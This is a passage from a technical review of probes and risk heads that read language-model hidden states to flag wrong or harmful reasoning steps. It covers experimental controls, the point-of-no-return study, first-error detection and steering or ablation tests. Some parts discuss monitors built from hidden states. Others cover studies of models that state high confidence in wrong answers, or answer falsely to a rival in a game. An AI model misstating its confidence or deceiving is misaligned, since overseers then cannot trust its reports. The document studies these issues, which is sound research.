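One could object that a head is supposed to predict failure, and models fail more often on hard problems. If information about difficulty improves the prediction, removing it makes the head worse for no good reason.

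This objection is right for forecasting. A system that decides whether to hand a problem to a stronger model should use every available predictor, including difficulty. But a prompt-only baseline may be enough for this.

The objection fails when the head is supposed to identify the faulty step. Suppose 2% of steps are faulty in traces for easy problems and 20% in traces for hard ones, and the two groups of traces have the same total number of steps. A head that detects only whether a problem is hard would give a high score to 91% of the faulty steps and 45% of the sound ones, for an AUROC of 0.73. But it would give every step in a trace the same score, so it couldn't do better than chance at finding the faulty step within a trace.

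Comparing steps within a trace doesn't fully solve the problem, because steps also differ in difficulty. Multiplying 37 by 48 is more error-prone than adding 2 and 3, so a head that flagged every long multiplication would rank the steps of a trace better than chance, but it would also flag the correct step "37 × 48 = 1,776". Only comparing that step with a wrong version of it, such as "37 × 48 = 1,766", can show whether the head responds to the error.

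The same distinction applies to harm. It is reasonable to look more closely when the topic is dangerous, but the topic doesn't justify blocking a particular step.

### The minimum controls for a per-step claim

A claim that a head detects faulty or harmful steps needs at least the following:

1. **Separate questions for training and testing.** All traces for a question belong on the same side of the split, as do all uses of an image, template or combination of objects.
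2. **A baseline of nuisance variables.** It should include the step's position and length, the tokens so far, the problem's difficulty, the probabilities of the model's own words, and whether the trace has already stated an answer. For finding the faulty step, it should also include a simple rule based on the trace's length, like the one Subhnil and colleagues used. The head has to add to the best of these.
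3. **A text baseline.** It should train on the same labels as the head and have access to the same prefix.
4. **A control task.** Random labels for each question or position show how much the head can memorise, which matters most for heads with a middle layer.
5. **Right and wrong versions of the same step.** The two should follow the same prefix and have similar length and wording. With 100 independent pairs, a head that guesses will usually rank between 40 and 60 correctly, so a score of 57% would prove little.
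6. **For harm, safe steps on the same dangerous topics.** The false-alarm rate on these steps should come from the threshold that the system will actually use.

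## Can a probe find the step where reasoning goes wrong?

To repair a failed trace, a system has to know which step to go back to. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether a probe can find that step, and compared their probes with a text classifier and a rule based on trace length. They ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 35,854 hard mathematics problems and sampled at least four traces per problem, for a total of 144,000 from each model. About 20% of the smaller model's traces and 17% of the larger one's ended in a wrong answer.

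### Three kinds of wrong trace

A wrong answer can have different causes. The problem may be too hard for the model, so that further attempts would also fail. The model may have had a fair chance of success throughout and been unlucky. Or the trace may have been going well until it reached a step that the model could not recover from.

Rollouts can separate these cases. Let $V_t$ be the probability that reasoning continued from the end of step $t$ reaches the right answer, which is one minus the continuation risk. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues take the highest such probability at step $t$ or later in the same trace,

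$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'},$$

and treat the trace as unrecoverable from step $t$ if $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. This gives three kinds of wrong trace:

- A *capability gap* is unrecoverable from step 0.
- A *near miss* stays recoverable to the end, although its answer is wrong.
- A *PIT* starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable partway through. The first step at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less is its PIT step.

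Here is an invented ten-step trace with eight rollouts from each tested prefix.

| End of step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rate from here on | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

All eight rollouts failed after step 4, but two succeeded after step 6, so the trace was still recoverable at step 4. The best rate first drops to 0.1 or below at step 8, which is the PIT step. A simpler rule that picks the first step with the lowest success rate would choose step 4. In the real data, the two rules chose the same step for only 15% of PITs with the 4B model and 12.5% with the 8B model.

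A single rollout can change the classification. If one of the eight rollouts after step 10 had succeeded, the last success rate would be 0.125 and the trace would be a near miss. With 16 rollouts, one success gives a rate of 0.0625, which is too low for a near miss.

Capability gaps make up 56% of the wrong traces at 4B and 53% at 8B. PITs account for 39% and 38%, and near misses for only 5% and 9%.

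### Telling right traces from wrong ones

The study's main probe, the confidence probe, predicts whether the final answer will be correct. It is a small transformer with 15 to 17 million weights that reads one position per step. In its training data, every step is labeled with whether the final answer was correct. The probe outputs the probability of success, so the risk score is one minus that probability.

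The text baseline uses eleven features of the written trace, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how many sentences the trace has. The table shows AUROC for predicting whether the answer is correct on new problems.

| Method | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, gradient-boosted classifier | 0.778 | 0.773 |
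| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Confidence probe, after removing length, difficulty and three other variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |

Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.05. The confidence probe failed this test, with a lead of 0.035 at 4B and 0.036 at 8B. The lead is too large to be due to chance, and adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04. The hidden states therefore add some information, but eleven simple features achieve almost nine tenths of the probe's improvement over chance.

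The result of this test depended on the choice of baseline. The probe beat the logistic regression by 0.059 and 0.071 on the two models, which would have been enough to pass on both.

### Which failures does the probe miss?

The confidence probe misses a wrong trace if it gives the finished trace at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Share of wrong traces missed | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 72% | 80% |
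| PITs | 71% | 81% |
| Near misses | 49% | 47% |

These rates depend heavily on the cutoff, so they can be very poor even though the probe's AUROC is 0.81. Since 83% of the 8B traces are correct, a calibrated probe with no information would score every trace 0.83 and miss every failure.

The difference between PITs and near misses is harder to dismiss. At 8B, a randomly chosen PIT had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues then controlled for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best success rate available from step 0. This reduced the gap in miss rates at 8B from 35 points to 12.5, still above the 8-point minimum they had set in advance. At 4B, the gap fell from 22 points to 3.7, below the minimum.

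One possible explanation is that a model that has fully committed to a wrong answer writes a confident ending, while a nearly correct answer still shows some hesitation. If so, the score partly measures commitment, and a system that relied on it would intervene least often when the model was most committed to a wrong answer.

The order depends on the probe as well as the hidden states. Another probe, the combined probe, used the same states but was trained on rollout success rates from wrong traces. It gave the PIT the higher score 40% of the time at 8B and 36% at 4B, compared with 76% and 67% for the confidence probe. The two probes also differed in which steps they could attend to, how they weighted steps and how long they were trained, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. Subhnil and colleagues think the labels are the main cause, since near misses by definition have higher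 success rates at the end.

Neither probe estimates continuation risk well here. At the end of the trace, a PIT has at most a 10% chance of success and a near miss has more than 10%, so a perfect estimate would never rank a PIT above a near miss. The rate of such rankings would be 0% instead of 40% or 76%. Another probe, the value probe, came much closer. It was trained only on rollout rates from PITs and near misses, and it ranked the near miss higher about 91% of the time on both models. That test had no text baseline, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on hidden states.

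Separating PITs from capability gaps would also be useful, because trying again is likely to help only with PITs. To do this, Subhnil and colleagues used transcoders, networks that approximate a model's MLP layers with many rarely active features. A classifier on these features, given one finished wrong trace per problem, had an AUROC of 0.721 at 8B, against 0.666 for the best of twelve baselines that didn't use hidden states. At 4B it scored 0.667 against 0.618, a margin of 0.049, just short of the required 0.05. The same classifier on ordinary hidden states scored below the best baseline on both models.

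### Guessing the step from the length of the trace

PIT steps tend to come late, with the median about 70% of the way through the trace at 4B and 75% at 8B. The length rule exploits this without reading the trace at all. For a trace with $L$ steps, it guesses

$$\hat t = \mathrm{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

where $f$ is a single number fitted on other problems. If $f$ is 0.75, the guess for a 21-step trace is 0.75 × 20 = 15. A guess is a hit if it lies within two steps of the PIT step, so the rule succeeds on this trace if the PIT step is anywhere from 13 to 17. In a six-step trace, the rule guesses step 4, and the allowed range covers most of the trace. Short traces make any method look good, so a hit rate means little without a baseline.

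The most direct competitor is the pointer probe, which was trained on the PIT steps of 8,971 traces. It reads the finished trace and picks the most likely PIT step. The table compares it with the value probe and a third probe, which learns from final answers and picks the step where its predicted success drops most. All three used only hidden states.

| Probe and test set | Probe's hit rate | Length rule's hit rate | Runs in which the probe won |
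|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B, 2,289 PITs | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer probe, 4B, 818 reference PITs | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Value probe, 4B, 205–242 reference PITs per run | 36.4% | 48.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Largest drop, 4B, same PITs as the value probe | 30.4% | 48.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Value probe, 8B, about 2,850 PITs per run | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The reference PITs come from a separate set of rollouts. The ten runs in the first row cover two versions of the training loss, and the 46.3% is for the better version.

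All ten runs used the same test traces, so the probe's ten losses to the rule are not independent. For the better version, the average gap was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +1.4, so the probe may be as good as the rule. But the probe had access to the trace's length as well as its hidden states, so matching a rule that has only one fitted number would still be a poor result.

Averaging the predictions of five pointer probes worked better. This ensemble scored 2.6 points above the length rule with one version of the loss (interval 0.2 to 5.0) and 1.7 points above it with the other (interval −0.7 to 4.0). This suggests that the probes pick up some information beyond length, but far too little to locate the step reliably.

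Position can also make a probe's score seem to react to the PIT step. On the 8B model, the confidence probe's predicted chance of success was 0.035 lower at the PIT step than at the trace's other steps. When Subhnil and colleagues compared the PIT step only with steps at a similar position, the difference shrank to 0.005. On the 4B model, it shrank from 0.021 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

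They also measured how far each step's hidden state was from the hidden states in correct traces for the same problem. This distance identified the PIT step with an AUROC of about 0.55, while the step's relative position alone scored 0.63 to 0.74.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for a similar distance in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*. They compared 100-token windows of each trace with attempts at the same problem that had the opposite outcome. The distance tended to rise when the success rate of rollouts fell from one window to the next, with a rank correlation of −0.42. This moderate association across many traces doesn't establish that the distance can pick out one step in a particular trace. Success rates and distances also tend to change in the same part of a trace, so position could explain some of the correlation.

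### Searching with rollouts

Rollouts can locate the PIT step without a probe. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that checks success rates at intervals through the trace, then narrows down the stretch where recovery is lost. The search came within two steps of the PIT step in 80.4% of the 818 reference traces and used an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace.

They warn that this figure isn't comparable with the probes' hit rates, because the search uses the same stored rollouts that define the PIT steps. A fair test would run the search on new rollouts. The search also takes a lot of compute. With four to eight rollouts per prefix, 6.6 prefixes require roughly 26 to 53 continuations, whereas a probe needs none.

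### Could a better experiment reverse the result?

The labels are noisy enough to hide a real signal. If a model recovers from a prefix 20% of the time, eight independent rollouts will all fail with probability $0.8^8$, or about 17%, and the prefix will look hopeless. Of the 815 shared traces classified as PITs with the reference set of rollouts, 84 fell into a different category with the larger set. If the labelled step is often more than two steps from the true one, even a perfect probe would have a low hit rate, and the highest possible score against these labels is unknown.

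The misaligned hidden states are probably a smaller problem than label noise. A processing mistake shifted each reading up to 512 tokens too early. Every step has at least 400 tokens, so the shift moves a reading back by about one step at most, and a prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps. The shift could still have removed useful information from the end of the trace. Subhnil and colleagues also think that label noise matters more, but they did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

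Identifying the PIT step has a further difficulty when a head scores steps as the model writes them, because the PIT step depends on what happens later. In the ten-step example, step 4 would have been the PIT step if the two rollouts after step 6 had failed. Subhnil and colleagues prove that no function of the prefix can always identify the PIT step when that step depends on how the trace continues. This can't explain the pointer probe's failure, since that probe had the finished trace as input.

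The results also come from one model family, one kind of task and a few probe designs. They are good evidence against these probes, but a better probe with better labels might still succeed.

### The first false step is a different target

Most work on locating errors looks for the first false step. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of solutions to mathematics problems, defines the task as finding the earliest error because later steps that build on it are hard to judge.

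The first false step and the PIT step can differ even in a short trace. In the pens example, the first false step is step 2, but the chance of success is still 0.30 after that step and 0.20 after step 3. If the trace had ended there with an answer of 14 euros, it would have been a near miss with no PIT step.

Models often recover from false steps. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into reasoning by Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models that Subhnil and colleagues used. On school word problems, the model corrected its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer without a visible correction in another 20.1%. On harder competition problems, the figures were 81.9% and 10.8%. Models may treat inserted errors differently from their own, but they also recover from natural errors outside mathematics.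 In *When to Intervene?* (2026), computer-use agents recovered unaided from 659 of 1,202 errors on one set of tasks and 66 of 201 on another.

The two targets can therefore produce very different labels for the same solutions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) labelled 860,000 solutions both with rollouts and with a language model that judged each step. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the solutions. Some of the disagreement must be noise, but the choice of labels also affected training. A process reward model trained on the rollout labels scored an average F1 of 40.1 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 46.5 for one trained on the judge's labels.

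First errors may also come much earlier than PIT steps. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that over 85% of shifts from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. They studied a model with only 1.5 billion weights and counted a segment as invalid only if its error prevented a correct answer, so differences in method may explain part of the gap between their figure and the late PIT steps. Measuring first errors and PIT steps on the same traces would show how far apart they usually are.

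### Does the geometry of hidden states reveal the first error?

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, report that hidden states can be used to locate the first false step. They average the hidden states within each step and treat a trace as a path through the space of these averages. They hypothesize that correct steps follow a stable pattern and that the first error makes the path jump away from it.

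One detector, called the teacher, measures each step relative to the correct steps of the same trace. It projects the result onto 16 directions in which first errors stand out, then scores the step from the size and direction of each movement. The teacher needs labels showing which steps are correct, even at test time, so it can't work as a monitor. A second detector, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's scores from raw hidden states and needs no labels at test time.

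| First-error accuracy | *ProcessBench* | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with labels at test time | 68.7% | 88.4% |
| Student | 34.4% | 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 24.4% | 68.8% |
| Entropy of the model's word choices | 46.3% | 43.8% |

The student did extremely well on PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with human labels for each step, but on *ProcessBench* it did worse than entropy, which requires no training. It also failed to transfer between models, with accuracy of 74% to 76% on the model it had trained on and 27% to 35% on others.

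The teacher's results are weak evidence that hidden states reveal errors, because using the labels can by itself separate correct steps from false ones. Suppose the hidden states were random and unrelated to correctness. If a trace has $n$ correct steps, the average squared distance from the mean of the correct steps is proportional to $1 - 1/n$ for those steps and $1 + 1/n$ for any other step. With two correct steps, the average squared distance would be three times as large for false steps as for correct ones. This effect doesn't depend on the model, so it might help explain why the teacher's accuracy stayed above 72% on every model.

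These findings don't conflict with those of Subhnil and colleagues, because a detector could find every false step without predicting which one the model would fail to recover from. Unlike Subhnil and colleagues, Alvarez and Baheri don't compare their detectors with a rule based on length or position. Such a rule could do well on any dataset where first errors tend to come at a similar point in the solution.

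### Choosing where to restart

A system may be able to repair a trace without locating either kind of step, if it can find a good place to restart. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a head with about 130,000 weights to choose a paragraph break in a failed trace. The system keeps everything up to that break, adds a user message telling the model to resolve the problem concisely, and lets the model continue. Training rewards the head more for breaks from which the model reaches the right answer more often.

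This system averaged 55.3% accuracy across four reasoning models and six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.1% for ordinary sampling. Much of the gain may come from the new message and the second attempt rather than the choice of break. But with the same message, the learned break worked better than a random break or one at the start of the trace, so the choice seems to help.

The head reads hidden states from a separate frozen model with 0.6 billion weights, which processes the finished text. The head worked almost as well on reasoning models it hadn't been trained on, with an average gain of 17.2 points instead of 18.2, so choosing a useful restart point doesn't seem to require the reasoning model's own hidden states. A trained head may not be necessary either, because the main comparison doesn't test it against a rule that always restarts at a fixed fraction of the trace.

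## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Papers about probes often describe a model as "knowing" that it is wrong. That description combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- *Decodability*: a classifier can predict from the hidden state whether a step is wrong.
- *Self-assessment*: the model has itself worked out whether the step is wrong, so the hidden state contains a verdict and not just material from which a classifier could reach one.
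- *Use*: the model's self-assessment affects what it writes next.

A monitor needs only decodability, because it acts on the score whether or not the model could act on the same information. Saying that the model knows it is wrong also requires self-assessment. Most people will take the phrase to imply use as well, because someone who knows about a mistake can usually correct it or at least admit it.

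### Reading a result or calculating it

After a model reads "327 + 471 =", its hidden state contains information about both numbers. A probe that correctly predicts 7 as the first digit of the sum might be reading a result the model has computed, or it might be doing the addition itself.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities using Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model. They trained probes on the model's hidden state at the equals sign in 800 three-digit additions, half of which the model answered correctly. In the last few layers, the probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy and the first digit of the true sum with over 90%. A probe that could read only the model's upcoming answer would have been right about the true sum half the time.

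Sun and colleagues then trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two input numbers, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. If the probes could add, the true sum should also have been readable there, but it became readable only in much later layers. They take this as evidence that the probes aren't doing the arithmetic. They think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information, which the model fails to turn into a correct output, than that the model stores a clean copy of the right answer.

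Their caution is justified, because the layer-5 result shows only that a small network with 560 training examples didn't learn to add from early hidden states. A probe on a later layer could still do the last part of the addition itself. For example, a late hidden state might contain the sum of the hundreds digits and, separately, whether the remaining digits carry over, and a probe could combine the two even if the model never did.

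A probe that reads the right answer also doesn't necessarily read the model's assessment of its own answer. One of Sun and colleagues' error detectors uses one probe to predict the digit the model is about to write and another to predict the digit of the true sum, and reports an error if the two differ. Most of their detectors were over 90% accurate. But this one makes the comparison outside the model, so its success doesn't show that the model makes the same comparison.

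When two properties always agree in the training data, the labels don't show which one a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the rules require. A probe trained only on those cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly by the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of case reached 1.000.

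The labels for a risk head usually come from an answer key or a grader, whereas self-assessment is the model's own verdict. Separating the two in an experiment requires cases where they disagree, such as correct steps that the model rejects when asked.

### High stated confidence in wrong answers

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that models detect their own reasoning errors internally but still express confidence in them. Their probe, a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of a finished trace, predicts whether the final answer is wrong. They trained it on one trace for each of 100 competition mathematics problems and chose the layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

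On 200 other problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, the probe predicted errors far better than the model's stated confidence did.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.823 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.721 |
| Probability of the model's own words | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.674 |

The model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of the wrong traces, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe estimated the chance of an error at above one half. For example, in a problem about how much milk a farmer collects in a week, the model multiplied the daily amount by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5, while the probe estimated a 0.932 chance of an error.

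The probe did less well on most of the other models that had a held-out test, where its AUROCs were between 0.724 and 0.852. The limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens may also have inflated the highest scores by causing unfinished traces to be marked wrong, a problem Kirin found on GSM8K. The last token of an unfinished trace would fall in the middle of the reasoning, which a probe could easily detect. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the training problems, compared with 62% for the 7B version, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. The 72B model's probe also had the highest cross-validated AUROC, 0.977. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many traces reached the limit.

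Unfinished traces are less of a concern for Yuan and colleagues' test at the end of the first step. The probe's AUROC there was 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on the words of that step. They interpret the gap as concealment. But the text classifier's input didn't include the problem, so the gap could reflect the problem's difficulty.

Comparing traces for the same problem gives better evidence. Across 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the probe's average score was 0.481 for wrong traces and 0.278 for right ones. The difference was much smaller for the 14B model (0.502 and 0.454). In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right traces scored slightly higher, which could be due to chance. The probe therefore seems to detect something about individual traces in some models, but this is only evidence that the information can be decoded,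 not that the model contains a hidden verdict.

### Adding, removing and replacing

To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change its hidden state while it runs and observe what it writes. If $h$ is the hidden state and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the two simplest changes are

$$\text{adding: } h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad \text{removing: } h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 1) and $v$ is (1, 0), adding $v$ with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 1), while removing it gives (0, 1). Adding, usually called steering, tests whether moving the state along the direction can change the model's behaviour. Removing, or ablation, is meant to test whether the behaviour depends on the direction. A third method, activation patching, replaces the whole state with one from another run to test whether the relevant information is present at that position.

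Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so each method needs a control. For example, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steers models along a direction from which a probe could read the answer before the reasoning began. This changed the final answer more often than the control, which steered at right angles to that direction, but the control also had a noticeable effect.

### Four attempts to correct wrong answers

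Yuan and colleagues tried to use their probe to improve Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in four ways:

1. **Steering.** They reduced or reversed the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction. The best settings raised accuracy from 53% to 56% on the smaller model and from 60% to 64% on the larger one. The strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 47%.
2. **Selection.** The probe chose among 12 traces per problem. On the smaller model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
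3. **Revision.** Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points on both models. Asking only when the answer was actually wrong raised it by 1 point.
4. **Patching.** Replacing hidden states in a wrong trace with states from a right one lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. Averaging the two states lowered it to 0%.

They conclude that the signal is a readout of how well the computation is going, and that changing it can't redirect the reasoning.

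Only steering and patching test whether the model uses the signal. Selection tests how well the probe ranks traces for the same problem, and revision mainly tests whether the model can fix an error once it's been pointed out. Even a perfect detector would have gained only 1 point in revision, so a better probe could hardly have helped.

The steering experiment also measures the wrong effect. If a model used an internal error signal, a strong signal should make it check its work. Removing the signal should then make the model miss more mistakes, and there is no reason to expect it to get better at mathematics. A more informative test would strengthen the signal at a correct step and measure whether the model rechecks that step.

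Their steering formula makes the result even harder to interpret. It is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which multiplies the component along $v$ by $1 - \alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$, a component of +2 becomes −2, but a component of −2 becomes +2. Strong steering can therefore push some states towards "error" and others away from it.

The patching seems to have disrupted the model generally more than it tested the error signal. If states from right traces could repair the reasoning, replacing the whole state should help more than averaging, or at least the two should give similar results. Full replacement left 35% of the answers correct and averaging left none, perhaps because the average of two unrelated states is unlike anything the model normally processes. The samples also appear to be tiny, since the published percentages fit a test of 23 problems for the smaller model and 15 for the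 larger. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which would be an increase from 5 correct answers to 7.

### Removing one direction may not remove the information

An ablation can leave behavior unchanged because the hidden state still contains the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example. Let $y$ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose the hidden state records it twice, as $(y, y)$. A probe that uses only the first number has the direction (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the changed states can read $y$ from the second number. If the model, like the new probe, uses the second number, its behavior won't change, even though that behavior depends entirely on $y$.

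The reverse mistake is possible too. If the model uses the first number, removing it will damage the model's behavior, even though the information is still available in the second.

Jiang tested this on small sequence models, using tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the changed states. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 cases.

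A stricter method, iterative nullspace projection, keeps removing directions and refitting the probe until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a preset limit. On the bit-tracking task and a permutation task, removing a single direction had lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. The stricter method removed 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing equally many random directions lowered accuracy by at most 3.9%. The models therefore depended on directions containing information that had seemed irrelevant to them.

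One run provides good evidence that a model didn't need the information at a particular layer. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new linear probe performed close to chance, but the model still solved the task.

Removing a single direction can be enough if it is the direction between the average states of the two classes. In the two-number example, the average is (1, 1) for errors and (0, 0) otherwise, and removing the direction between them turns every state into (0, 0), which erases $y$. For any property with two values, this removal makes the two averages equal, so a linear probe trained with the usual loss can't improve on a constant guess for the same data. Refitting the probe is a quick way to check whether the removal worked.

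Jiang's method removes only what a linear probe can read, and most of the models tested were tiny. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million weights, the probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before the method reached its limit on the number of directions removed. The removed directions may also contain other information that the task requires.

### What the null results mean

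Jiang's criticism applies to the steering experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which changed a single probe direction and included no refitted probe. The direction may also have been wrong. They trained the probe on hidden states whose entries had been rescaled to have the same spread, so a weight of $w$ on a rescaled entry corresponds to $w/s$ on the original entry, where $s$ is that entry's original spread. The simplified code in their paper doesn't include this conversion.

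Null results from adding a direction need a different explanation, since adding doesn't depend on erasing anything. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three million weights to solve number puzzles. In one, the model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. Multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, but multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 gives 425. By the end of a trace, a probe could predict, with an AUROC of about 0.94, whether the answer would be correct.

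They then added directions from probes, from the difference between average states, and from an optimiser that searched for a vector to make correct answers more likely. None consistently helped. In a comparison on 256 problems, the best interventions corrected 5 answers and made 3 or 4 others wrong. The changes did affect the length of the model's traces and how often it backtracked.

This is good evidence against a simple "be correct" direction. But the right move differs in every puzzle, so a fixed vector can't specify which numbers to combine. The model could still use a correctness signal to trigger backtracking.

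*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar null result for medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. None of 29 steering setups reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 questions. The same code could steer the model's refusals, so a programming error probably doesn't explain the null result.

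Erasing the error-related information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The model therefore depends on something that the erasure removed. Liu attributes the drop to overlap between the error-related directions and those the model needs to answer the question. If so, erasing them would lower accuracy whether or not they contain a self-assessment.

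A direction can also be readable but have little influence at the moment of the test. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, approximate the effect of a small movement along $v$ on the probability of words that express a concept as

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

Here $p$ contains the current probabilities of the possible next tokens, $J$ describes how their scores respond to changes in the hidden state, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The first factor measures how strongly the output responds, and the last measures whether it moves towards words that express the concept. The middle factor equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of those words. If words of doubt such as "wait" have a probability of 0.001, this factor is about 0.03, compared with 0.40 when the probability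 is 0.2. The same change to the hidden state could therefore have about a thirteenth of the effect at the lower probability.

Shafran and Geva found that the most effective directions also change with the context. Restricting probes to directions that the rest of the model responds to improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection got only 3% worse. They didn't study reasoning errors, but their results are a reason to doubt conclusions drawn from using one fixed direction in every context.

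### What good causal evidence would look like

Experiments on factual questions come closer to showing that a model uses a self-assessment. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then judged whether its answers were correct. Kumaran and colleagues measured this ability with d′, which is 0 when the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Corrupting the answer's tokens lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state in a single layer at the line break after the answer recovered about 74% of the loss.

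Restoring the states at two later positions had no effect, although probes could predict the model's judgment from those positions too. So probes can read information at positions where the model doesn't use it. Removing the state at the line break alone also had no effect, but in some middle layers, removing it together with the last token of the answer did more damage than removing the last token alone. The model seems to keep overlapping information in both places, the same problem Jiang found with directions.

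These results are evidence that a model assesses its own answer and uses that assessment, but the evidence covers only a model told to judge its answer. Even then, the model accepted 68% of its wrong answers.

Changing a model's confidence can also change whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced the rate at which it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. However, some of this effect is built into the steering direction, because the examples used to derive it were chosen by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining.

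Some evidence suggests that steering can make answers more accurate. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-7B along a correctness direction on questions that invite common misconceptions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at one extreme and 52% at the other. Steering along random directions, or directions at right angles to the correctness direction, changed the error rate by less than one point. Cho and colleagues also call the correctness direction necessary because a probe fails once it is erased, but that test measures detection, not what the model writes.

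For a risk head, the best test would use right and wrong versions of the same step. In the pens example, researchers could raise the head's score after "Four packs cost 8 euros" and see whether the model rechecks a correct sum more often. Lowering the score after "Four packs cost 6 euros" should make the model correct the mistake less often. Researchers should change only the part of the hidden state that the head reads, since swapping in the whole state from the wrong step would also bring in the number 6. Changes along random directions, or along directions for general hesitation or problem difficulty, should have much less effect. If the experiment removes information, researchers should refit the head to check that the information is gone.

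### Why a head can be useful without this evidence

A head can give a useful warning even if the model doesn't use the information the head reads. Liu's steering failed, but a probe for correctness could still help decide which answers to withhold. Its detection was weak, with an AUROC of 0.610 on a separate test set, compared with at most 0.569 for five measures of the model's uncertainty.

A system can also respond to a warning by prompting the model to redo the step. Sun and colleagues used a probe to flag 200 addition steps in word problems, of which 178 were wrong, and asked the model to redo each one. With the best prompts, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Re-prompting fixed few of the errors here, but a system could also send the flagged steps to a calculator, a stronger model or a person.

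## Do the scores hold on new data, and can they be read as probabilities?

A random split takes the training and test examples from the same datasets. The test questions are new, but they share topics, format and source with the training questions, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a head will do on other data.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

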